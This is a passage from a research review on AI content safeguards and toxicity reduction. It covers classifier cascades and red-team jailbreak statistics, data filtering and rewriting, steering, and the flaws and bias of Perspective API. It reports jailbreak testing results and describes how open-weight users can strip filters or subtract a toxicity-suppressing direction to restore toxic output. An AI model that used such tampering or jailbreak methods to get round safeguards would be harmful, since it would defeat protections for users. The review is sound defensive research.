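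In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer is usefully detailed if it scores at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

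| Design | Serious failures | Test queries | Computing cost | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the computing power of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system uses roughly 1% of the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

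The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000, when the team ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure in the paper includes everything the system flagged. Some of that may have been harmful, so the true false positive rate could be lower.

Anthropic also compares the figure with the 2025 system's 0.38% and reports an 87% drop. Context can explain little of that drop, because when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with separate classifiers, it flagged only 0.073% of traffic.

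### How strong is the robustness claim?

The strongest argument for the exchange classifier is that testers found serious failures in it less often. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design, or 0.019 per thousand, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, or 0.009 per thousand. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a reduction of more than half.

The counts are too small to establish that. At the older design's rate, we would expect about 4 failures in 226,000 queries, which is not far from the 2 observed. If the two designs were equally strong and the 15 failures fell at random across all 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have 2 or fewer about 25% of the time. The same calculation for the final system, which had 1 failure in 198,000 queries, gives about 15%.

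Pooling the three newer designs gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and a result at least that favourable would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats every query as an independent attempt, whereas one skilled tester who finds a weakness may produce several failures from it.

The tests also differed in more than their classifiers. The older design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. For the last two designs, the team replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers practice questions with the marking criteria. Some of these changes should have made the testers more effective, which would make the newer results more impressive, but the size of this effect is unknown. The most convincing comparison would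 have the same people attack both designs on the same model with the same questions.

No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade or the final system. Experts outside the programme found some for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. The exchange classifier is probably an improvement, because its input includes the request as well as everything the older response classifier received. That is a stronger reason to favour it than the number of universal jailbreaks found.

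The counts also cover only traffic that passes through the classifiers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

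## The case for changing the model instead

Filtering and steering don't change the model. It still writes insults when its output is filtered, and still gives insulting tokens high logits that steering must lower. Some researchers prefer to train this tendency out of the model, mainly because a separate safeguard protects people only while someone runs it.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can make sure that every response passes through its filter or the code that adjusts the logits. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters, or weights, and then leave out the filter or delete that code. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) call such modification the defining challenge for open-weight safety.

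Ordinary safety training is only a partial answer. O'Brien and colleagues report that further training can undo existing methods for making models resist tampering within a few hundred steps. More ambitious proposals therefore change the data the model first learns from.

### Further training and filtered data

The early evidence dates from 2020 and 2021. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents, its toxicity probability fell from 0.48 to 0.23 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic ones. Further training on toxic documents raised it to 0.77 and 0.96, respectively.

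PPLM, which steers the hidden states, seemed to do better, at 0.17 and 0.49. But because PPLM is slow, the team generated only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, 0.17 in 10 tries would correspond to about 0.37 in 25, which is worse than the result for further training. Risks vary between prompts, so the true figure is probably lower, and it is unclear which method was better.

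Further training starts from a model that has already learned from toxic text. Gehman and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had memorised some of this text, or that it is especially hard to unlearn. Welbl and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch on filtered text. They scored the documents in C4, a large collection of web text, with Perspective API and discarded those above a threshold. The table gives toxicity probabilities for the resulting models, with and without their output filter.

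| Documents removed | Share kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic, with output filter | Toxic, with output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The output filter alone did better than even the strictest data filter. A model trained only on documents scoring 0.05 or less still produced toxic text for 17% of non-toxic prompts. This may be partly because a document can score low overall and still contain an abusive sentence.

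Filtering both the training data and the model's output worked better than either alone. This makes sense because resampling depends on the model producing an acceptable draft. If cleaner training data lowers the chance of a toxic draft from 95% to 80%, the chance that four drafts are all toxic falls from 81% to 41%. Adding PPLM to the strictest combination did not reduce toxicity probability further.

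### What the model loses

The strictest filter discarded 78% of the documents, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the rest predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each token, rose by 7% on the cleanest documents and by 34% on toxic ones. The loss also rose more on text about and by some minority groups. Human raters, however, noticed little difference in grammar or coherence.

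A model needs to recognise abuse, even if we don't want it to be good at predicting toxic text. Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on each model's hidden states, and its F1 score was 0.73 for the strictly filtered model and 0.78 for the unfiltered one. A drop like this could weaken steering methods such as SASA, which use the hidden states to tell toxic text from harmless text.

A milder data filter seems to offer a better tradeoff. Removing only the documents that scored above 0.2 raised the loss on the cleanest text from 2.30 to 2.33. With the output filter added, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.02, almost as low as with the strictest data filter. On toxic prompts it was 0.16, twice as high as with the strictest one.

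More precise filtering might also do less damage to a model's other abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that knew little medicine but still understood biology. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents did less damage to biology for the same loss of medical ability, and the advantage grew with model size. A model trained on unfiltered data could match their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with over 7,000 times less computing power. Matching the document-filtered model took about 30 times less.

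Filtering out medical knowledge can have different effects from filtering out toxicity, though. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones. They contrast this with earlier work on toxicity, in which cleaner training data made it harder to teach models to respond properly to toxic requests.

### The argument for keeping toxic data

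In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that some toxic training data can make a model easier to detoxify later. They trained versions of OLMo, an open model with one billion parameters, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They steered each version by shifting the outputs of 30 attention heads. The table compares the clean version with the one whose training data was 10% toxic. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model predicts ordinary text less well.

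| Training data | Steering | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 31.2 | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 20.4 | 28.3 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 13.3 | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 46.1 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 20.1 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 14.3 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 7.1 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The strongest setting gives the lowest toxicity but also the highest loss, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar losses. At a loss of about 2.9, the model that had seen toxic data was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8), which focuses on implicit hate, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3).

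Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so steering can reduce it with less effect on the model's other behavior. The benefit also appeared with DPO, a preference alignment method that changes the weights. After DPO, the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 for the model trained on clean data and 13.0 for the one trained on 10% toxic data, and their losses were nearly the same.

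A company that always applies the steering could benefit from the toxic data in this recipe. But if a user of an open-weight model switches the steering off, the model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts is 46.1, compared with 31.2 for the clean model.

### Rewriting toxic training data

Rewriting toxic text is a compromise between deleting it and leaving it in. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, argue that steering cannot completely suppress a model's toxicity and that the dataset is the place to fix it. Their pipeline, HSPD, has four steps:

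1. A language model, the rewriter, receives a toxic text and an instruction to make it harmless while keeping its meaning.
2. A smaller model trained on toxic text steers the rewriter away from toxic words.
3. The rewriter produces 18 versions, three at each of six temperatures.
4. The system keeps the version with the best average of two scores, one for low toxicity and one for similarity to the original.

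The steering in step 2 is a form of contrastive decoding, the family of methods that compare two models' predictions, as DExperts does. At each token, the system measures how far apart the predictions of the rewriter and the toxic model are. It converts this distance, δ, into a strength between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

It then selects the tokens that the toxic model favours most relative to the rewriter, and lowers only those:

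new logit = rewriter's logit − α × |toxic model's logit|

With a larger α, the system also selects more tokens. Suppose δ is 0.5, which gives an α of 0.29. An insult has a logit of 3.0 in the rewriter and 8.0 in the toxic model, and a neutral word has a logit of 2.5 in the rewriter. If the system selects only the insult, the insult's logit falls to about 0.7, and its probability drops from 62% to 14% if these two words are the only candidates.

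Shao and colleagues rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned four older models on the result. The table gives toxicity probabilities on ToxiGen prompts about the kinds of hate the rewritten data covered. UniDetox, an earlier method, fine-tunes models on synthetic non-toxic text.

| Model | Untreated | DExperts | UniDetox | HSPD | Perplexity, untreated → HSPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 |
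| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 |

HSPD produced the lowest toxicity on all four models, but it made their writing less fluent and less varied. Perplexity more than doubled for two of them, and the variety of three-word sequences in GPT2-XL's output fell by half. Scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by 1 to 4 points.

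The results are weaker evidence for cleaning the original training data than the paper suggests. The team fine-tuned already trained models on only 640 rewritten texts each, which is closer to the further training that Gehman and colleagues tried in 2020 than to training from scratch. The Detoxify classifier also both helped choose the rewrites and scored the final models, which favours HSPD.

HSPD itself depends on steering, so the results don't show that steering is useless. When GPT2-XL learned from texts rewritten with the instruction alone, its toxicity probability was 0.48. Adding contrastive decoding lowered this to 0.26. The benefit nearly disappeared with the largest rewriter (7 billion parameters), so a better rewriter may make the extra steering unnecessary.

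A rewrite can also remove the rude words but keep the prejudice. In one of the paper's examples, the narrator still feels uneasy whenever a black man enters the bookshop.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied rewriting on a much larger scale. They turned harmful web pages into about 100 billion tokens of safer text and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch. In one example, a page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The training data also included model refusals and tags marking harmful passages. During generation, the system steered away from words likely to lead to a tag.

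The share of successful attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with some increase in over-refusal. These attacks cover a broader range of harmful content than toxicity, and the lowest figure again comes from changing the data and steering the output together.

### Training and steering on the same models

Coalson, Bae and colleagues provide a more direct comparison of the two approaches. Their 2025 paper, *IF-Guide*, introduces a method that estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output. It selects about 2% of the tokens and trains the model to make them less likely:

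loss = −(sum of ln p over ordinary tokens) + λ × (sum of ln p over selected tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gives each token, and λ, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. This loss lowers the probabilities of the selected tokens, whereas filtering would only stop the model from learning them.

The team trained small models from scratch on one billion tokens of web text. The table gives results for Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters. RAD is the steering method that scores candidate words with a separate model.

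| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.335 | 0.848 | 50.9% |
| Removing toxic training examples | 0.201 | 0.513 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 0.174 | 0.692 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 0.022 | 0.254 | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.029 | 0.101 | 46.4% |
| IF-Guide and RAD | 0.003 | 0.037 | 47.4% |

Steering beat both data filtering and DPO by a wide margin. IF-Guide was about as good as steering on non-toxic prompts and much better on toxic ones, but it lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 4.5 points. Data filtering harmed the model less than in Welbl and colleagues' experiment, probably because the threshold was looser and clean text replaced the removed examples.

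Detoxify produced the scores above, and Coalson and colleagues had also used it to help choose the examples that guide IF-Guide. The gap between IF-Guide and RAD narrows under a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity, which scored IF-Guide at 0.230 across all prompts, RAD at 0.278 and the untreated model at 0.563.

### Who controls the model

A change to the weights remains when a user removes safeguards outside the model, but a determined user may still be able to reverse it. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in the IF-Guide model's hidden states that suppresses toxicity. When they subtracted a large enough multiple of it during generation, the toxicity probability rose to 1.0. Similar changes to the ordinary model left the probability between 0.47 and 0.69. Anyone with the weights could make this adjustment without retraining the model.

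The best evidence for lasting protection comes from work on dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about those threats. But when the team tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

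O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no special knowledge. Abusive comments are also easier for an attacker to obtain than biology data. The team's biology dataset belongs to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to create, while DExperts built a useful model of toxic writing from only about 650 abusive comments.

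A company that controls deployment has reason to change the model if doing so adds enough to filtering and steering to justify the cost, while an open-weight developer also needs the improvement to survive tampering. To test both, researchers could train versions of a current model on unfiltered, filtered and rewritten data, then give each the same instruction tuning. They could compare the versions with and without a modern guard model and steering, at equal rates of over-refusal and equal performance on ordinary tasks. They would then remove the guard model and steering and give attackers a fixed budget for further training. Open-weight developers would have good reason to pay for cleaner data if the versions trained on it remained much less toxic, but not if training on a few hundred abusive comments erased the difference.

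## Does a lower toxicity score mean less harm?

A lower toxicity score means less toxic text, up to a point. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate the output of their filtered and steered models, and the human ratings fell along with Perspective API's scores. After the strongest interventions, however, most of the text that still scored high did not seem toxic to the raters. Both the scores and the ratings also measure only the text, not whether the people using a model come to less harm.

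### What the human raters found

The team prepared 300 continuations for each combination of model and safeguards, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation. The raters also saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to any toxicity already there. The team discarded "not sure" answers and averaged the rest, counting "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0. High scores are rare after detoxification, so the team included extra high-scoring continuations and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling.

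On average, models with lower Perspective scores also received lower toxicity ratings from human raters. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, the raters found much less toxicity than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the safeguards became stronger. After strong intervention, most of these continuations were false positives, many of them harmless text that mentioned particular groups.

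Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalises the scores against a collection that is half toxic and half harmless. In such a collection, a text that scores 0.8 has an 80% chance of being toxic, which means that this score is four times as common among toxic texts as among harmless ones. If r is the share of toxic text in some other collection, and the four-to-one ratio still holds, then

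P(toxic | score of 0.8) = 4r / (4r + 1 − r)

With this classifier, a high-scoring text has an 80% chance of being toxic when half the texts are toxic, 31% when one in ten is, and 4% when one in a hundred is. A safeguard that makes toxic text rarer therefore makes each remaining high score less likely to be correct, even if the classifier stays the same.

Safeguards also remove some kinds of text more readily than others. Suppose Perspective scores 100 continuations above 0.75, of which 80 are toxic and 20 are harmless. A filter built on a different classifier might remove 76 of the toxic ones but only 4 of the harmless ones, because it doesn't make the same mistakes. Of the 20 left, 16 would be harmless, so lowering the score further would mostly suppress harmless text. Welbl and colleagues similarly found it unclear from their results whether further optimisation would reduce toxicity as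 people judge it or only worsen the side effects.

The test format also caused some errors. Cutting a continuation off after 20 tokens can reduce "assessment" to its first three letters, which a classifier may label as a vulgar word. The human evaluation used longer samples and dropped unfinished sentences. Classifier scores and human ratings tended to agree better on longer text.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. The team measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha:

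alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Across all the models, the raters' agreement was 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance, so no classifier could match all of them.

### One classifier in several roles

Welbl and colleagues kept Perspective API out of their output filter so it could serve as a separate check. When the same classifier both guides a model and scores its output, the remaining errors are toxic texts that the classifier misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 continuations are toxic and the classifier detects 60 of them. Removing everything the classifier flags brings measured toxicity to zero but leaves 40 toxic continuations, which a person or a different classifier might find.

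Researchers relied widely on Perspective API. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 tested it as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it. Using it both to filter training data and to evaluate the resulting model can make its errors look like improvements. If the classifier wrongly rates some harmless slang as toxic, filtering removes that slang from the training data, the model uses it less, and the model's toxicity score falls.

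The review wrongly lists DExperts among the methods whose training labels came from Perspective scores. DExperts steers generation with a toxic and a non-toxic model, and Liu and colleagues trained both on comments labelled by people. Testing it with Perspective is therefore less circular than the review implies. The method and the test are still probably based on similar definitions of toxicity, because the comments came from a dataset by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective.

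TRACE, the earlier look-ahead method on which LTLA builds, shows the same overlap as the LTLA study more clearly. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) trained the steering classifier on Perspective scores and graded the results with Perspective API.

On Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, TRACE cut the toxicity probability measured by Perspective API from 0.23 to 0.02, while DPO, which changes the model's weights, cut it to 0.06. GPT-4o-mini also rated the three systems on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is non-toxic. The unmodified model got 4.39, DPO 4.65 and TRACE 4.69. These ratings confirm that TRACE reduces toxicity, but they show almost no advantage over DPO, which had three times TRACE's toxicity according to Perspective API. The two scales aren't equivalent, so this doesn't prove that the advantage is an artefact, but it's a good reason not to rely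 on the Perspective API result alone.

### Scores that change over time

Another problem with using Perspective API to measure toxicity is that Jigsaw retrained it without giving researchers a way to use the old version. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the 2020 benchmark RealToxicityPrompts. They report that the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, although the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. Of the roughly 25,000 full sentences that had scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,000 still did.

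Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores rose for several prompts containing unusual compound swear words. The newer version may well be the better classifier, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones.

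The same team rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time and had been running for only about six months. On HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of outputs that count as toxic, the results of 13 models changed and 24 models moved in the ranking, though the least toxic models hardly moved. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. When many models have similar results, a small change in score can move a model many places, so the old ranking was fragile even without any retraining of the models.

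Retraining of Perspective API probably also explains why Liu and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.520 for unsteered GPT-2 Large in 2021, while Weng and colleagues reported 0.254 in 2025 for the same 10,000 prompts and sampling settings. *Goodtriever* (2023) connects the two results. In that paper, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues used a newer version of Perspective API to rescore text that several older methods had generated. For DExperts, they generated new text instead of rescoring the old output.

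| Method | Liu and colleagues, 2021 | *Goodtriever*, 2023 | Weng and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 0.25 | 0.254 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.24 | 0.518 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 0.09 | 0.360 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.06 | 0.217 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.02 | 0.128 |
| TRACE | – | – | 0.016 |

Rescoring the same text from PPLM, GeDi and further training lowered the toxicity figures by between half and three-quarters. The unsteered GPT-2 figures from 2023 and 2025 are almost identical. Retraining of the toxicity scorer is therefore by far the most likely cause of the drop from 0.520 to 0.254.

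The 2025 column mixes old and new scores, since its figures for the four older methods come from the 2021 paper, according to an appendix. The figures for TRACE and GPT-2 are both recent, so comparing them can show that TRACE reduces GPT-2's toxicity. The column is not enough to establish that TRACE beats DExperts. It lists DExperts at 0.128, eight times TRACE's 0.016, but the 2023 figure for DExperts is 0.02, which is practically level with TRACE. DExperts also had a slightly lower perplexity in 2023, at 27.2, than TRACE's 29.8. TRACE's real advantage may be speed, since it adds about 10% to the running time and DExperts at least doubles it.

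Yidou-Weng and colleagues repeated the same inconsistency in their later paper on LTLA. The introduction calls GPT-2's 0.254 "average toxicity" and the results section calls it maximum toxicity, but the full table in the appendix lists it as the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25. A reader who took the introduction literally would misjudge how toxic GPT-2's typical output is.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the text their models generate, record when they scored it, and rescore older text before comparing methods. Researchers will soon be unable to follow that advice with Perspective API.

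### After Perspective API

Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026 and is offering no direct help with migration. Researchers were still using it in January 2026, when Zhang and colleagues chose it partly for its "established credibility in academic research", while acknowledging evidence of bias. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this fixed record for comparison, but after the closure no one will be able to get a Perspective score for a new model's output.

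Hartmann and colleagues argue that Jigsaw's tool was never valid enough for how it came to be used. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but under its instructions to raters, either was enough. It is also doubtful that toxicity drives people away. The review cites a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

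Critics also object that some researchers treated a toxicity score as a measure of hate speech or political incivility. In one test on tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 score above 0.33 against human judgements of incivility. According to another study in the review, the service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text. A 150-word chatbot answer has roughly 900 characters, so abuse in the last 400 or so would not affect the score.

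From these failures, the review derives ten requirements for a successor.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version of the model, data and metric |
| Validity | A clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
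| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for every language |
| Independence | Open-source code, separate from any vendor and from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Weights, training data and rating instructions open to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | A definition developed with the communities affected, with their disagreements preserved |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and fixes |
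| Sustainability | Funding that survives the loss of any one funder |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects the same definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, much as Perspective API did. Guard models that accept a written policy make the definition explicit, but whoever writes the policy chooses that definition, and researchers rarely track versions. The review didn't test any of these tools against its requirements.

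An open-weight guard model seems the most practical choice for now, because researchers can keep a copy and publish the exact policy they used. This avoids silent retraining but doesn't make the guard transparent. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the steering method of the same name, lists the training data of several guards. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard all use at least some in-house data, whereas WildGuard and NemotronGuard use named datasets.

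### How well the replacements agree with people

Guard models can agree with people very closely on some tasks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) compared WildGuard with a human annotator who did not know its verdicts or which model and defence had produced each response. They agreed on 525 of 540 responses, or 97.2%. But they were judging whether the model had behaved appropriately, for example by refusing a harmful request, which is often easier to decide than whether a remark is disrespectful. Raw agreement can also overstate how good a judge is, because if 90% of the responses are appropriate, a judge that approves everything will be right 90% of the time.

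The ranking of guard models can change with the benchmark. The survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) reports that ShieldGemma outperforms WildGuard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found the opposite. WildGuard averaged 79.9 on one group of benchmarks and 85.8 on another, while the largest ShieldGemma averaged 65.9 and 70.0. ShieldGemma was still about 8 points ahead on one benchmark in that report. A guard's score depends on how closely its policy matches the benchmark's labels, so researchers need to compare the guard's output with people's judgements of the kind of text they want to measure.

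General-purpose language models can also judge toxicity. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), which tested models in languages spoken in Singapore, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93.25% of 400 items. On separate test sentences with known labels, its accuracy was 98.7% in English, 93.7% in Malay and 93.3% in Tamil. Its error rate was about five times as high in Tamil as in English.

Agreement looks weaker when the judge rates how toxic a text is. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, rejected Perspective API because its score expresses how likely a text is to be toxic, not how toxic it is. Scores from an OpenAI model correlated at 0.77 with human ratings, and those from a small Gemma model at 0.72. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 59% and 52% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers chose Gemma because the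 OpenAI model cost nearly ten times as much.

It is unclear whether a specialised judge is better than a general one. *ORFuzz* (2025) trained a judge on users' ratings, and its F1 score for predicting which requests people found toxic was 37% higher than that of the next-best model in a comparison that included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. But *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), which studied rewritten toxic text in nine languages, found that a dedicated toxicity classifier beat all the language-model judges only in Chinese and correlated poorly with human ratings in the other languages. A specialised judge probably has an advantage mainly on text like its training examples.

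A different approach is to ask a model how a whole group would react. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 people from the group it targeted. They asked language models what percentage of that group, such as women, would find each comment toxic. One model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

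That is useful for a study that can hire only one or two raters, but the standard is low. If a group is evenly split over a comment, the average of k yes-or-no answers has a typical error of √(0.25/k), which is 25 percentage points for four people. Amin and colleagues also expect models to do worse on small or very specific groups, and found that letting a model reason at length before answering could make its estimates less accurate.

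These studies used different texts and asked different questions, so researchers can't use their figures to rank the replacements. They could instead take texts from the archive of Perspective scores that also have human ratings, run each replacement on them, and compare its errors with Perspective's. They would need to exclude any texts that a replacement had seen in training.

### Measuring harm to users

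The same sentence can get the same toxicity rating and do very different amounts of harm, depending on the user's situation. A rater is paid to read an isolated text and has no stake in the conversation. A user may be upset, may have asked for the abusive words in order to translate them, or may have received similar remarks for weeks. A safeguard can also cause harm that a toxicity rating does not measure, such as by withholding an answer that someone needed.

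None of the filtering and steering experiments discussed so far followed users to find out whether a safeguard left them better off. The field experiment on social media feeds comes closer because it changed what people saw and then measured time spent, advertisements seen and content consumed. But these measures don't show whether users were better off, since people can spend more time on a site that makes them miserable.

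To study harm, researchers would randomly assign consenting adult chatbot users to one of two safeguards for several weeks. Both safeguards should meet a basic standard, so that nobody goes unprotected. The researchers would choose the outcomes in advance, including reports of insulting or threatening replies, distress measured by a questionnaire, and whether people got the help they asked for. They would also have to follow users who stopped using the chatbot, since the people it hurt most may be the first to leave.

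Such a study would need to be large, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 reports an abusive reply during the study and the better safeguard halves that rate. The researchers would need about 47,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Only a company with a widely used chatbot could easily run a trial of that size, so outside researchers would need its cooperation. The trial would also not measure harm to people who never use the chatbot, such as the target of an abusive message that a user generates and sends. Researchers would have to trace what users do with the text and survey the people who receive it to measure that harm.

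## Whose harmless text is blocked or degraded?

Toxicity classifiers flag harmless text by or about minorities more often than other harmless text, and safeguards that rely on these classifiers inherit the errors. An output filter may block a harmless answer about gay parents. Steered decoding may give a worse answer to someone who writes in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Experiments from 2021 found large disparities in small models. Some newer guard models make fewer of these errors, but tests from 2025 and 2026 do not show that the disparity has disappeared.

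### How classifiers learn the bias

Part of the problem starts with the people who label the training data. Xu, Pathak and colleagues explain in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) that crowdworkers often don't know African American English and mistake harmless sentences for toxic ones. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sabadin, Harding and Kingston describe a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. Annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them the probable dialect. The review also covers a 2022 study, which found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

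The choice of training comments adds to the bias. A lot of online abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic comments. Suppose a training set has 100,000 comments, of which 10,000 are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 500 toxic and 500 harmless ones. A comment chosen at random has a 10% chance of being toxic, but one with the word has a 50% chance. A classifier that uses little else in the sentence will make fewer errors on this data if it treats the word as a sign of toxicity, and it will then treat the word the same way in a wedding announcement.

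Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective API gave a score above 0.5 to 27.9% of real tweets in African American English and 15.4% of those in "white-aligned" English, the variety more typical of white Americans. The two sets contained different tweets, so some of the difference could come from what people were saying.

Changing the model instead of filtering its output does not avoid the problem. A biased classifier can remove African American English from the training data, and preference alignment can penalise it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models, which score responses during preference alignment, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect and often preferred the alternative.

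### Four methods on GPT-2 Medium

Xu and colleagues tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 Medium: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM (which adjusts hidden states), GeDi (which reweights candidate words) and an output filter that returned the least toxic of ten drafts. All four relied on the same Jigsaw collection of comments that people had rated for toxicity.

The team then measured perplexity on three sets of harmless tweets: tweets in white-aligned English, equivalent tweets in African American English, and 1,000 tweets that mentioned minorities. The first two sets had the same content, so topic could not explain a difference in perplexity between them.

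PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. This means the typical probability of each token fell by about half in the first group and by more than three quarters in the second.

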